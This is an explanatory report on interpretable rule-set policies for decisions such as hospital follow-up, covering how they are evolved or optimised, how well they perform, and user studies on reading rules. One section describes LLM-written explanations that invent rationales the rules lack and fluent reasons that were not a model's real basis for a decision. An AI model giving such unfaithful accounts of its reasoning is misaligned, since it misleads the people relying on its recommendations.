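# Rule-set policies and explanations written by language models: do they make decisions more trustworthy?

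## Rules, recommendations and explanations in plain language

A rule-set policy is a set of IF-THEN rules for choosing actions, written so that anyone can read them. A hospital could use one to recommend a treatment, or a lender to recommend approving or refusing a loan, usually with a person making the final choice. A large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can turn the rules into ordinary prose for that person. Many of the researchers who build such systems expect the prose to make decisions more trustworthy. That expectation depends on several claims, any of which could be false even if the others are true.

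### A policy with three lines

In decision research, a policy is a procedure that maps the facts of a case to a recommended action. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, write it as a function π(X), where X is whatever an institution has recorded about a person and π(X) is one of the actions the institution can take. A policy must recommend an action for every case that might come up, including cases nobody considered when writing it.

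Rule-set policies are much older than machine learning. Liu and colleagues point out that an organization without a predictive model typically sorts people by hand-written eligibility categories, such as priority groups for housing vouchers. Today an algorithm can also learn the rules from past records.

Take a hospital that wants fewer patients to return soon after they go home. For each patient it can send a nurse, telephone or post a letter. Here is an invented policy for choosing among the three:

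- Rule 1: IF the patient is 65 or over AND has two or more earlier admissions, THEN send a nurse.
- Rule 2: IF the patient lives alone AND has one or more earlier admissions, THEN telephone.
- Default: send a letter.

Each rule has conditions and an action, and the action applies only if all the conditions hold. The default covers everyone who matches neither rule. Staff read the lines from the top and stop at the first match, which makes this a rule list (other systems combine the matching rules in other ways). A woman of 70 who lives alone and has three earlier admissions matches both rules and gets the nurse. A man of 64 who lives with his family and has five earlier admissions gets a letter. That second result looks like a mistake, and the policy's main attraction is that a doctor can find it by working through the rules by hand, and object to it.

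### Predicting an outcome and recommending an action

*Machine Learning Prescriptive Canvas for Optimizing Business Outcomes* puts the difference between prediction and recommendation in two short questions: the 2022 paper pairs "What will happen?" with "What to do?". A textbook chapter on evolved neural networks, *Neuroevolution of Behavior*, gives the same distinction in symbols. C is the context, A the action and O the outcome, and there are two models:

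Predictor: Pd(C, A) = O′

Prescriptor: Ps(C) = A

For the hospital, C is the patient's age, household and history, A is the nurse, the telephone call or the letter, and O is whether the patient comes back within, say, 30 days. The predictor takes a patient and an action and returns an estimate O′ of the outcome. The prescriptor, or policy, takes only the patient and returns an action.

Developers can train a predictor on past records because the records include outcomes, such as which patients returned to the hospital. But the records don't include what the best action would have been, so developers search for a policy by testing candidates on the predictor, which serves as a surrogate, or stand-in, for the world. In the chapter's main example, the COVID-19 pandemic, one network estimated how case numbers would develop under a given set of restrictions. The developers used it to search for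 policies that kept both case numbers and the severity of the restrictions low.

A tempting shortcut is to predict which patients are likely to come back and send the nurse to them. Liu and colleagues explain what this leaves out. Write Y(0) for a patient's outcome without a visit and Y(1) for the same patient's outcome with one. Targeting by risk uses only

E[Y(0) | X],

the average outcome without a visit among patients with the facts X. Targeting by effect uses

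E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X],

the average difference that a visit makes to such patients. The two can pick out different people. A patient with very advanced heart disease may be almost certain to return whatever the hospital does, while someone less ill who has muddled up two prescriptions may need only one visit to stay at home.

Identifying patients at high risk does not by itself show what will help them. *TARGET-READ* (2023), a notice from the clinical trials unit CTU Bern, describes a randomized trial in Switzerland that assigned 1,386 patients at high risk of readmission either to a programme of support around their discharge or to a control group. The programme showed no visible benefit. Within 30 days, 21% of the patients in the programme and 19% of the control group had died or had an unplanned readmission.

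Some designs separate the forecast from the recommendation. *Data-Driven Decisions for Reducing Readmissions for Heart Failure* first forecasts each patient's chance of readmission within 30 days. A separate cost-benefit analysis then combines the forecast with assumptions about what a prevention programme costs and achieves, and recommends who should have a place. The forecast alone does not determine the decision. In an example from Liu and colleagues, American courts use the same predictions of whether a defendant will fail to appear both to decide on jail before trial and to recommend supervised release, which may mean electronic monitoring in one county and counselling in another.

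Forecasts are also easier to check than recommendations. The hospital can compare a forecast of readmission with what happened a month later. But if it follows a recommendation to send a nurse, it will never observe how that patient would have done with a letter. Someone reading a recommendation therefore depends heavily on what others tell them about the evidence behind it.

### Transparent models and explanations added afterwards

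The hospital's policy is a transparent model because the printed rules are the entire mechanism. A neural network could do the same job with many thousands of numerical weights, but printing them would not help anyone understand its decisions. Researchers have developed ways to explain such opaque models after training, called post hoc explanations.

*NeuroRule* (Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen, 2026) describes the two best-known methods for explaining a neural network's output, LIME and SHAP. To explain why a network recommended a nurse for one patient, LIME makes many slightly altered copies of that patient's data (a few years younger, one admission fewer), runs them through the network and fits a simple linear formula to the outputs. The formula holds only for similar patients, and a different set of copies can produce a different explanation. SHAP uses a result from game theory to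 calculate how much each fact about the patient contributed to the output. With either method, the hospital gets an explanation that is separate from the network and may be wrong.

Printed rules have no such gap, and their developers present this as the main advantage. *EVOTER* (Shahrzad, Hodjat and Miikkulainen, 2022) presents a system that evolves rule sets by repeatedly varying and selecting them. One of these rule sets balances a pole on a moving cart with a single rule and a default. It pushes left if 0.11 times the cube of the cart's velocity is less than 0.87 times the pole's angle, and otherwise pushes right. The whole rule is visible, though few people would call it intuitive. *Evolutionary Surrogate-Assisted Prescription* (Shahrzad and Miikkulainen, 2025) describes the result as "trust by construction rather than by post-hoc explanation".

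The slogan applies to less than it seems to, because the surrogate in their method is itself a neural network. The finished rules would show exactly which patients get a nurse, but the search would have settled on 65 rather than 60 because of an opaque model and the data behind it.

NeuroRule is a mixed case. It evolves rules to copy a neural network, and scores each candidate by how often it agrees with the network. The rules are transparent if the hospital uses them to make decisions, but they are an explanation added afterwards if it keeps the network and consults the rules to understand it.

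Researchers use "explainable" in nearly opposite ways. Shahrzad, Hodjat and Miikkulainen reserve it for models whose inner workings are open to view. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025) calls a model interpretable if people can understand its workings without further processing, and uses "explainability" for models that are too complex for that and need secondary methods. The terms "transparent model" and "after-the-fact explanation" are clumsier but harder to confuse.

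### What a language model does when someone asks it to explain

Transparent rules can still be hard to read. One of the rule sets in *EVOTER* recommends drugs for hospital patients with diabetes, and its conditions multiply yes-or-no facts by decimals and compare the results. The researchers had a domain expert rewrite these rules in plain English and suggested that LLMs could do this in future.

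An LLM is a neural network that has learned from a vast amount of text to continue a passage, with further training to make it follow instructions. Given a rule and a request to explain it, the model produces text that fits the rule, the request and the patterns it absorbed in training. It needs no hospital records to do so, and unless someone supplies them it has none. Rule 1 in logical notation is

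(age ≥ 65) ∧ (earlier admissions ≥ 2) → send a nurse,

where ∧ means "and". Asked to explain this to a ward manager, an LLM might write:

> The first weeks at home are risky for older patients who have been in and out of hospital. A visiting nurse can check that they are taking the right medicines and spot a problem before it leads to another stay. We therefore recommend a nurse visit for patients aged 65 or over with two or more earlier admissions.

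The last sentence is a restatement of the rule in ordinary words. The two before it are a rationale, an argument for the recommendation. They may well be true, but they did not come from Rule 1, which contains an age, a number of admissions and an action, and no reasons.

Published examples are similar. *BOOLXLLM* (Cheng, Kadıoğlu and Wang, 2026) uses a rule that classes a bank's customer as likely to sign up for a product if the last call lasted more than 550 seconds, the bank had been in touch within the past 100 days, or the month is March. The LLM's explanation adds that long calls often indicate engagement, and that customers may have had more money in March because of "tax refunds in some countries", although the rule contains nothing about tax.

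An LLM can also make the recommendation itself and explain it, but then there is no printed rule to compare the explanation with. *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making* (Cheng, Wang and Ghose, 2026), which trains a model to judge mortgage applications, warns that such a model can give fluent reasons that were not the real basis of its decision. To address this, the model is trained to write its reasoning and explanation before its decision, and the whole sequence is rewarded when the decision is correct. The aim is a faithful explanation, which *Making Sense of the Unsensible* (2025) defines as one that accurately reflects how the model arrived at its result. The same paper calls an explanation plausible if its audience finds it understandable and convincing, and an explanation can have either property without the other.

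### The argument for prose

Written out in full, the case for adding prose to a rule-set policy has four premises:

1. People can understand the rules.
2. The prose has the same content as the rules, so that anyone who followed it would treat every patient in the same way.
3. The prose conveys how well the evidence supports the recommendation.
4. People who read the prose tell good recommendations from bad ones better than they would without it.

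The conclusion is that prose makes decisions more trustworthy.

Any one of these premises can fail even when the others hold. A ward manager may read Rule 1 and not notice what happens to the man of 64. An LLM may write "several admissions" where the rule has "two or more". An accurate paragraph may omit whether the hospital has sent nurses to thousands of such patients or to a dozen. And a manager who knows all of this may still accept bad recommendations as readily as good ones.

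The claim that people can understand the rules is also hard to reconcile with the reason for explaining them in prose. BOOLXLLM uses LLMs because formal rules can seem abstract to people without technical training. Readers who cannot follow a rule need the prose most, but they cannot check it against the rule, so they are the least able to notice when it is wrong.

In the conclusion, "trustworthy" means that a decision deserves to be relied on. *Explainability of Large Language Models* defines trust as users' willingness to adopt a system and believe its conclusions, which they can have without good grounds.

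Optimism about plain-language explanations comes mostly from people who build explanation systems. Shahrzad, Hodjat and Miikkulainen expect plain-language versions of rules to help users with different levels of expertise and to make adoption easier. *LLMs for Explainable AI* (2025), a survey, argues that natural-language explanations make a model's outputs easier to understand and so foster trust. Researchers who take this view often ask readers for their own impressions. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), for example, has people rate their understanding and trust with and without LLM-generated explanations.

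Doubts come mainly from researchers who measure decisions. Liu and colleagues argue that institutions should judge a decision tool by how it affects people's choices and the outcomes that follow, not by predictive accuracy alone. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) addresses the worry that these explanations create false trust, and draws on earlier work about when people should follow a machine's advice.

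Some builders share the doubts. *RLIE* (2025), which presents a system for learning rules in natural language, lists "over-trusting rule-based rationales in high-stakes settings" among the risks of its own approach. *Generating trustworthy explanations with a language model enriched by fuzzy rule-based systems* joins rules to an LLM partly to curb the LLM's tendency to make things up and explain too much.

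## How a rule-set policy is built and how it reaches a decision

### Rule sets, rule lists and trees

In the strict sense, a rule set is an OR of ANDs. Chiu (2025), in *An Algorithm for Identifying Interpretable Subgroups With Elevated Treatment Effects*, defines it in terms of groups of people. Each condition, such as "aged 65 or over", picks out a group. A rule is the intersection of such groups, so it covers the people who meet all its conditions. A rule set is the union of its rules, so it covers anyone who matches at least one of them:

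IF (A AND B) OR (C) THEN treat.

Chiu measures a rule set's complexity by counting the conditions in all its rules. The hospital's policy scores four, which is very low.

When a policy only decides whether to take one action, the order of its rules makes no difference, because someone who matches three rules gets the same action as someone who matches one. But the hospital has three actions to choose from, so a patient can match rules for different actions.

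A rule list settles such conflicts by order. Zhang, Laber and colleagues (2015), in *Using Decision Lists to Construct Interpretable and Parsimonious Treatment Regimes*, write a list as

{(c₁, a₁), (c₂, a₂), …, (c_L, a_L), a₀},

where each c is a condition (possibly a compound one), each a is an action and a₀ is the default. Action a₂ goes to the patients who meet c₂ but not c₁, action a₃ to those who meet c₃ but neither c₁ nor c₂, and so on. Every rule after the first therefore has an unwritten condition. In full, Rule 2 of the hospital's policy covers patients who live alone, have one or more earlier admissions and are not people of 65 or over with two or more earlier admissions. Anyone who reads Rule 2 on its own will misapply it.

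In a decision tree, staff start with one question, and each answer leads to another question or to an action. Every patient ends up at exactly one end point, called a leaf, so there are no conflicts. Turning a tree into a rule set is easy, because each path from the first question to a leaf is a rule. Turning a rule set into a tree can produce a bulky tree. Chiu gives an example of two rules, each with three conditions, that need a tree four questions deep. A tree for the hospital's policy could start by asking whether the patient has two or more earlier admissions. It would have six leaves. Two of them would be for telephone calls, because the patients Rule 2 covers would be on different branches.

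### When two rules match

A rule set with several actions needs a convention for patients who match more than one rule. Shahrzad and colleagues' EVOTER first collects the actions of all matching rules. Depending on the task, it then carries out only the first, the one with the highest weight, or all of them.

Suppose Rule 1 gives the nurse a weight of 0.4 and Rule 2 gives the telephone call a weight of 0.7. The woman of 70 who lives alone and has three earlier admissions matches both rules.

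| Convention | What she gets |
|---|---|
| First match | A nurse |
| First match, with Rules 1 and 2 swapped | A telephone call |
| Highest weight | A telephone call |
| All matches | A nurse and a telephone call |

The conditions and actions are the same in every row, so they do not determine the decision on their own. A person or an LLM explaining the rules without knowing the convention can only guess the decision. Cases that match several rules can be common. In EVOTER's rules for heart failure, which use weights, about four rules match the average patient.

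A limited budget can also override a rule. *Conditional Average Treatment Effect Distillation for Hypothetical State-Intervention Targeting Under Budget Constraints* (2026) gives an example in which a rule covers 19 people aged 42.5 or under with a low score for family history of diabetes. The predicted benefit of intervening is 19.2 percentage points, but the policy excludes them because there isn't capacity for everyone who would benefit and other groups rank higher.

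### How EVOTER evolves a rule set

EVOTER's grammar determines which rules it can produce. Each condition compares a feature of the case with a number or another feature. Shahrzad and Miikkulainen write that each feature can have a coefficient between 0 and 1, a power of up to 3 and a time lag of up to 9 steps. For example, one rule evolved for intensive care patients includes the condition Mean[4] < 72.75 mmHg, which means that average blood pressure four minutes earlier was below 72.75 mmHg.

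For the hospital, EVOTER could produce a condition like this invented one:

0.90 × admissions[0] > 0.80 × admissions[1],

where [0] stands for this year and [1] for last year. For anyone with between one and nine admissions last year, it simply means "at least as many admissions this year as last", though few people would see that at a glance.

The richer grammar allows shorter rules. EVOTER's rule for balancing a pole on a cart needs only one condition. Shahrzad and colleagues show that a decision tree with four levels of questions only approximates this rule, by dividing the input space into blocks.

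The search for good rules works like breeding:

1. EVOTER creates a population of random rule sets (100 in the medical experiments) and scores each one.
2. It chooses two parents by tournament, which means drawing a few rule sets at random and keeping the best.
3. It combines them in one of three ways, chosen at random. It can join the top of one parent's list to the bottom of the other's, or pick each rule from either parent. It can also merge the conditions of rules that have the same action. Merging Rule 1 with another parent's "IF the patient lives alone, THEN send a nurse" would give a nurse only to patients who live alone, are 65 or over and have two or more earlier admissions.
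4. It makes random changes, called mutations. A mutation can alter a threshold, a time lag or an action, add or delete a whole rule, change the order of the rules or replace the default. EVOTER rejects changes that make no sense, such as adding "under 50" to a rule for people over 65.
5. It removes redundant conditions, scores the offspring and starts again from step 2.

Each rule also has a counter, *times_applied*, which goes up by one whenever a case in the data meets the rule's conditions. Rules with a count of zero are not used in breeding. A rule can have a high count and still rarely determine the decision if another rule usually takes precedence.

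The default rule also helps the search. EVOTER often finds the most common action first and makes it the default. The other rules then handle exceptions.

Evolution is slow, partly because every candidate must be scored on all the data. In *GPU-Accelerated Rule Evaluation and Evolution*, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen (2024) make scoring at least five times faster by running it on graphics processors. They also tune the rules' coefficients with the method used to train neural networks. In their example, tuning alone raises the accuracy of a random rule set for classifying breast tumours from 21.05% to 92.40%.

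They describe the logical structure as intact, but tuning changes the meaning of the rules a good deal. Before tuning, one rule classes a tumour as benign if, among other things, its mean area is above 0.29. After tuning, the condition is −(mean area) > −0.24, which means a mean area *below* 0.24. Another condition now has a coefficient of −7275.88. Anyone can still print the rules, but reading them takes more care.

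### Scoring policies with a predictor

Developers can score each candidate policy for the pole on the cart in a simulator, but a hospital cannot try out thousands of half-finished policies on its patients. To avoid such trials, the method in *Effective Reinforcement Learning through Evolutionary Surrogate-Assisted Prescription* (Francon, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2020) scores candidates with a predictor, called the surrogate. The method, known as ESP, originally evolved neural networks, and EVOTER's developers later used it to evolve rule sets.

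Once the predictor f(x, a) can estimate the outcome of action a for patient x, the developers search for the rule set π that maximizes

(1/n) × [f(x₁, π(x₁)) + … + f(xₙ, π(xₙ))],

the average predicted outcome if all n patients on record had received the action that π recommends. Here are invented predictions for three patients, as percentage chances of staying out of hospital for 30 days:

| Patient | Letter | Telephone | Nurse |
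|---|---|---|---|
| Woman of 70, lives alone, three earlier admissions | 60 | 66 | 78 |
| Man of 64, lives with family, five earlier admissions | 50 | 55 | 70 |
| Woman of 40, lives alone, one earlier admission | 90 | 93 | 94 |

The hospital's policy, read as a rule list, gives the three patients a nurse, a letter and a telephone call. Its score is (78 + 50 + 93) / 3 = 73.7. If a mutation deletes the age condition from Rule 1, the man of 64 gets a nurse too. The score rises to 80.3, which gives the new policy a better chance of producing offspring.

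Sending a nurse to everyone would score higher still, at 80.7, so the search also needs to account for costs. Given several objectives, ESP produces a range of policies, each of which can improve on one objective only by doing worse on another. People then choose among them.

Francon and colleagues intended the organization to try the best policy in the real world after the search, add the results to its records, retrain the predictor and search again. *Optimizing Chlorination in Water Distribution Systems via Surrogate-assisted Neuroevolution* (2026) follows a similar cycle with neural-network policies, retraining the predictor on a mixture of the initial data and new data from the best policies. EVOTER's experiments on heart failure and diabetes used historical records and did not try the rules on patients.

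The hospital can read π but not f, which may be a neural network or a random forest (a model that combines the predictions of many decision trees). If f overestimates how much nurses help people over 65, the search will favour rules that send nurses to them, and the resulting rules will look just as sensible as well-founded ones. A wide search can make this worse because it keeps the candidates with the highest predictions, and some of those predictions are high by mistake.

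Francon and colleagues found, by contrast, that the errors of any one predictor mattered less because their policies evolved against a series of retrained predictors. This protection depends on collecting new data from the real world.

Shahrzad and colleagues could check their method directly on the task of balancing a pole on a cart. They trained a predictor on 100 examples and evolved rules against it. The result was almost the same as the rule evolved in the simulator itself. They had no simulator to compare against for the heart-failure and diabetes records.

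### Other ways to learn readable policies

Other research groups also combine an opaque outcome model with a readable policy, but search for the policy differently. *Counterfactual Optimal Action Trees (COAT)* (Drissi, Ettl and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that sets prices for seat upgrades at a major airline. The airline needs rules such as charging $650 for a first-class upgrade if the flight is between two particular airports, the customer bought the ticket within 7 days of departure, and the plane leaves before 11 a.m. on a weekday.

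The outcome model estimates how likely a customer is to buy the upgrade at each price. Past sales can bias this estimate because the airline charged more where it expected more demand, so a simple model might estimate that higher prices make customers more likely to buy. Similarly, if a hospital sends nurses mainly to its sickest patients, nurse visits will look harmful in its records.

Drissi and colleagues use what statisticians call a doubly robust estimate, which corrects the predictions. Amram, Dunn and Zhuo (2020), in *Optimal Policy Trees*, write it as

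Γ = ŷ + (y − ŷ) / p̂ if the person received the action, and Γ = ŷ if not.

Here ŷ is the predicted outcome under the action, y is the observed outcome and p̂ is the estimated probability that such a person would receive the action. Suppose a model predicts that patients of a certain kind have a 70% chance of staying at home after a nurse's visit, and a quarter of these patients received one. A visited patient who stayed at home counts as 0.7 + 0.3/0.25 = 1.9. A visited patient who did not stay at home counts as 0.7 − 0.7/0.25 = −2.1. Patients who were not visited each count as 0.7.

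These values make no sense for any one patient, but their average over many patients is sound. If the true chance is 50%, the average is 0.5, even though the model predicted 0.7. The estimate is called doubly robust because it works if either the outcome model or the probabilities are right. It still requires the records to include everything that influenced both the choice of action and the outcome. Zhang and colleagues, who use the same kind of estimate, note that nobody can test this assumption with observational data.

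COAT then chooses the rules. It considers combinations of simple conditions such as "market = A to B" and solves an optimization problem. The chosen rules must have the highest total predicted revenue, stay within a maximum number (50 per market at the airline) and satisfy

Σⱼ aᵢⱼ zⱼ = 1 for every past booking i,

where zⱼ is 1 if the system selects rule j and aᵢⱼ is 1 if that rule covers booking i. In other words, exactly one rule applies to each past booking. No order or weights are necessary, which removes the problem of the woman of 70. There can still be gaps, though. If a new booking has a combination of features that never occurred in the data, the system uses a default price or the rule for the most similar past bookings.

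In a 17-week trial of COAT in 12 markets, upgrade revenue per booking was 6.9% higher than in a weighted combination of comparable markets. The gain was 0.5% in the first six weeks and 8.9% after that, as the system learned from new prices. This is better evidence than most readable policies have, because customers were responding to real prices. But the trial compared COAT with the airline's old pricing, so we can't tell from it whether an opaque policy would have earned more.

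Zhang and colleagues build rule lists for medicine one clause at a time, first finding the best list with a single clause, then the best second clause to add, and so on. Their list for chronic depression recommends the antidepressant nefazodone for patients who score above 1 for somatic anxiety and above 2 for retardation (slowed movement and thought). Of the rest, those who score above 23 for general anxiety and above 2 for sleep disturbance get psychotherapy, and everyone else gets both treatments.

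Each clause has at most two variables, and each variable has a threshold. Zhang and colleagues chose thresholds over weighted sums because clinicians see thresholds more often. That is also a reason to be wary of EVOTER's coefficients. Because the clauses are checked in order, patients who match the first one can skip the measurements that only later clauses need. If two lists have the same estimated value, the procedure picks the one that needs fewer measurements.

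Building rules one at a time can miss the best combination. According to *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning* (2025), policy-tree methods avoid this by searching exhaustively for the best tree, but this takes more computation. *Fast Learning of Optimal Policy Trees* (2025) presents a faster way to do this search.

### What readability costs in performance

To test whether readable policies lead to much worse outcomes, Shahrzad and colleagues evolved rule sets and neural networks for the same task and scored both with the same predictor. For heart failure, the death rate was 10.8% with the best rule set and 10.7% with the best neural network, averaged over ten runs. This gap was not statistically significant (p = 0.76), meaning that chance alone would often produce a difference at least as large.

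These deaths are predictions from a random forest. Its predictions for new patients had a Matthews correlation of 0.33 with the actual outcomes, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The experiment therefore shows that evolution can fit rules to this predictor about as well as it can fit neural networks, but not how many patients would survive under either policy.

The two "interventions", ejection fraction and serum creatinine, are also strange because a doctor cannot prescribe either one. Ejection fraction is the share of its blood that the heart pumps out with each beat, and serum creatinine is a blood measure of kidney function. The doctor would still have to find a treatment that changes them.

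For diabetes, the neural networks did better on both objectives, with p = 0.0012 for readmission and p = 0.0327 for where patients went after discharge. Shahrzad and colleagues call the difference barely significant and note that the confidence intervals overlap. But intervals can overlap when a difference is real, and p = 0.0012 is fairly strong evidence of a real difference in readmission. The difference may well be too small to matter in practice. Even so, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen's summary of both experiments, "virtually no accuracy cost", fits heart failure better than diabetes.

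In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that developers should build models that are interpretable from the start instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. Goerigk and Hartisch (2022) take up this argument in *A Framework for Inherently Interpretable Optimization Models*. In their tests on finding short routes, they find that requiring a readable rule can make solutions only slightly worse. They do not claim that the procedure for finding the rule is interpretable. Chiu cites Rudin's argument for high-stakes decisions in particular, where a wrong recommendation can do serious harm and people need to see the reasons for it.

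A common objection is that readable models perform as well as opaque ones only on tabular data, meaning rows and columns with familiar headings such as age and number of admissions. Shahrzad and colleagues, who developed EVOTER, largely accept this. They recommend rule sets for tabular data and say that deep learning is often the better choice for text, sound, images and video. A doctor could read a rule about the brightness of a single pixel but would learn nothing from it.

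Even on tabular data, policy trees do not always perform as well as opaque methods. Amram and colleagues compared policy trees with opaque methods based on random forests, using artificial data with ten features and a known best action for every case. When the effect of treatment changed in steps, for example above a certain threshold, the trees quickly learned the best policy and often needed less data than the opaque methods. When the effect depended on the sum of five features, the trees learned more slowly. When it depended on the squares of several features, the trees never caught up with the opaque methods, however much data they had.

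The policy trees' performance depended on how the treatment effect varied from case to case. A patient's risk of readmission may depend on dozens of facts in complicated ways, but if a nurse's visit helps exactly those patients with two or more earlier admissions, a policy with one threshold is as good as any neural network. In the tests by Amram and colleagues, complicated patterns in the outcomes without treatment made an older kind of tree perform worse, because it has to predict outcomes and choose actions at the same time, but did not have this effect on the policy trees.

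EVOTER's conditions can raise features to powers and compare one feature with another, so they can handle some effects that ordinary decision trees can't. But each condition can involve at most two features, so approximating a benefit that depends on the sum of five features would still take many rules.

For images, Shahrzad and colleagues suggest combining a neural network with readable rules. The network would measure the size, position and texture of a lump in an X-ray, and the rules would use those measurements. A doctor could then check the rules and compare the measurements with the image, but could not see how the network arrived at them.

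## Whether people can understand and use rules

The hospital's policy has three lines and no technical vocabulary, so it may seem odd to ask whether people can understand it. But a ward manager may need to do several different things with the rules:

- read one rule and see whom it covers
- work out what a particular patient gets
- foresee how the recommendation would change if something about the patient changed
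- notice that a rule is wrong

People can do one of these and fail at the next. For example, Rule 2 gives a telephone call to a woman of 40 who lives alone and has three earlier admissions. At 65 she would match Rule 1, which comes first, and get a nurse instead. A manager who reads Rule 2 might still expect her to get the call, because that rule does not mention age. A manager who sees that she would get a nurse may still not know whether 65 is a sensible threshold, because that depends on facts about patients and nurses that the rules don't contain.

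*No silver bullet* (2023) sets a strict standard for explaining why a readable model gave a certain output. The explanation should list facts about the case that guarantee the output whatever the other facts are, and nothing unnecessary. For the man of 64 who lives with his family and gets a letter, the explanation is his age and household, not his five admissions. For the woman of 40, it is her age, her living alone and her three earlier admissions. Her age belongs in the explanation although Rule 2 doesn't mention it, so finding the explanation takes some thought even with only three lines of rules.

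### Size as a stand-in for understanding

Researchers often assume, without testing it, that people will understand a model or an explanation. *Evaluating XAI* (van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues, 2021) cites a review of 62 articles on explanations produced by AI systems. Of these articles, 97% stressed that explanations serve a user need, but 41% did not test their explanations on users.

A cheaper option is to measure the model. Shahrzad and colleagues count the conditions in EVOTER's rule sets and compare them with the number of decision points in other models. They also use two standard scores from statistics, the Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

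AIC = 2k − 2 ln(L)

BIC = k ln(n) − 2 ln(L)

Here k is the number of parameters, n is the number of cases and L is the likelihood, which is higher the better the model fits the data. Lower scores are better. Both formulas penalize poor fit and size, but they differ in how much each parameter adds to the score.

Statisticians use these scores to choose between models, and neither formula has a term for the reader. One of EVOTER's tests, which sorts 150 iris flowers into three species, shows what AIC adds up:

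| | Decision tree | EVOTER |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Parameters (k) | 50 | 5 |
| Penalty for size (2k) | 100 | 10 |
| Penalty for poor fit (the rest) | 0 | 73 |
| AIC | 100 | 83 |

Most of EVOTER's AIC score comes from how well it fits the flower data. In a similar test on breast tumours, the model's size accounts for only 10 of its 795 points. A model could therefore get a much better AIC without becoming any easier to read.

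Counting conditions comes closer to measuring the work a reader has to do, but it gives every condition the same weight. "Aged 65 or over" counts as one condition, and so does the comparison of a cart's velocity cubed with a pole's angle. The count also ignores order, so Rule 2 of the hospital's policy counts as two conditions even though a reader has to check Rule 1 first.

Some of the counts for the competing models also look too high. For recognizing activities such as walking and sitting from a phone's sensors, Shahrzad and colleagues give the decision tree 262,143 parameters and EVOTER 35. But the tree learned from about 7,200 examples, and each of its end points needs at least one, so it can't have had more than about 7,200 questions. 262,143 is 2¹⁸ − 1, the number of questions in a completely full tree with 18 levels, which suggests they counted the questions such a tree could hold.

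Even the corrected tree might be unreadable, and counting is a reasonable way to rule out such models. Shahrzad and colleagues call the scores proxies and acknowledge that understanding also depends on psychology and on how well a model fits what people know about the subject. But they conclude from the scores that EVOTER is "significantly more explainable" than the alternatives, which only a test with readers could establish.

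### Ordered lists cause mistakes

In 2016, Himabindu Lakkaraju, Stephen Bach and Jure Leskovec ran one of the best-known tests of this kind. They gave each of 47 Stanford students on a data-mining course either an unordered rule set or an ordered rule list for diagnosing diseases, both learned from the same medical records. Each student answered ten true-or-false questions, such as whether certain facts were enough to be sure that a patient had lung cancer. Each also wrote two short descriptions of the patients the rules would diagnose with a particular disease.

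| | Unordered set | Ordered list |
|---|---|---|
| Correct descriptions | 81% | 17% |
| Correct true-or-false answers | 97% | 82% |
| Average time for a correct description | 113 seconds | 397 seconds |
| Average time for a true-or-false answer | 28 seconds | 36 seconds |

Students with the list often overlooked the unwritten conditions that come from earlier rules, as in Rule 2 of the hospital's policy.

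The 17% figure comes from an unusually hard task, because a full description written from a list has to account for every earlier rule. Someone who only wants to know what one patient gets can stop at the first rule that matches. The gap on the true-or-false questions is probably a better guide to everyday use, and it is still large. The two models also came from different learning methods, so they differed in content as well as format.

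In *Multi-Value Rule Sets*, Wang (2017) also found that an ordered list did worst. The paper introduces rules that allow several values in one condition; for example, "lives in California, Texas, Arizona or Oregon AND is married or divorced" replaces eight separate rules. Wang sent an online quiz to 70 undergraduates who had been taking a machine-learning class for a few weeks, and 66 passed a screening question about rules. Each student then saw five models for predicting whether credit-card customers would default, each from a different learning method, and made two predictions with each model.

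Students made the most mistakes with the ordered lists, although these weren't the longest models. The lists had 15 conditions on average, while the models from two older methods had 23 and 35. Wang suggests that the "else-if" links between the rules caused the mistakes. That is plausible, but the comparison may not be strictly between ordered and unordered models. Wang treats the other four methods as unordered, whereas Lakkaraju and colleagues class one of them, CBA, as ordered.

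Length did affect speed. Students needed less than half as much time for Wang's compact rules as for either of the two longest models.

A decision tree can be easier to use than a shorter rule list. Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, showed 46 graduate students with a background in machine learning two readable approximations of an opaque model that predicted diabetes risk: a tree with 31 nodes (questions and end points together) and a much shorter rule list. The students answered five questions about each and did better with the tree (p = 0.02). One question about the list required them to see that only its first three lines mattered for patients taking arthritis medication, and 65% answered correctly, compared with 91% on the corresponding question about the tree.

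This is probably because a reader can ignore most of a tree. A binary tree with 31 nodes has 15 questions and 16 end points, but each patient follows only one path. By contrast, to understand a late rule in a list, the reader has to keep all the earlier ones in mind. For example, Bastani and colleagues note that relating the first rule of their list to the sixth means reasoning about the four in between.

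They also compared a 15-node tree with an unordered rule set, using models that balance a pole on a cart, and found no statistically significant difference. The experiments therefore suggest that the order of the rules is the main problem, but they don't show whether trees are better than unordered sets.

All three groups of researchers had an interest in the result. Lakkaraju and colleagues developed the method that produced the rule sets, Wang developed the multi-value rules, and Bastani and colleagues developed the method for extracting trees. Still, each group was promoting a different format, and ordered lists performed poorly each time.

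Unordered sets are easy to read because each rule makes sense on its own, but this only works if the rules seldom conflict. Lakkaraju and colleagues designed their method to avoid overlapping rules. When rules overlap more, reading them one at a time is no longer enough, and these tests hardly cover that case.

### What slows readers down

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, measured how different kinds of complexity affect people using rules. They invented aliens with food preferences and illnesses so participants could not rely on what they already knew. Each rule linked observations about an alien to groups of foods or drugs that would suit it.

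Participants did three tasks. In simulation, they worked out a recommendation from the rules. In verification, they judged whether a given recommendation agreed with the rules. In the counterfactual task, they judged whether changing one observation would change whether the recommendation was right. The researchers recruited 900 people online and analysed the answers of 367. Most of those excluded had failed the practice questions.

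New concepts slowed people down the most. In the hospital's policy, a new concept might be "frail", defined as "65 or over with two or more earlier admissions", which the rules could then use by name. Each added concept slowed participants by about six seconds, and each added line by about one. The effect of length was statistically significant in only one of the two settings (food and medicine). Repeating the same condition in several rules made no significant difference. *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019), a conference paper on the same experiments, also ranks concepts first, then length, then repetition.

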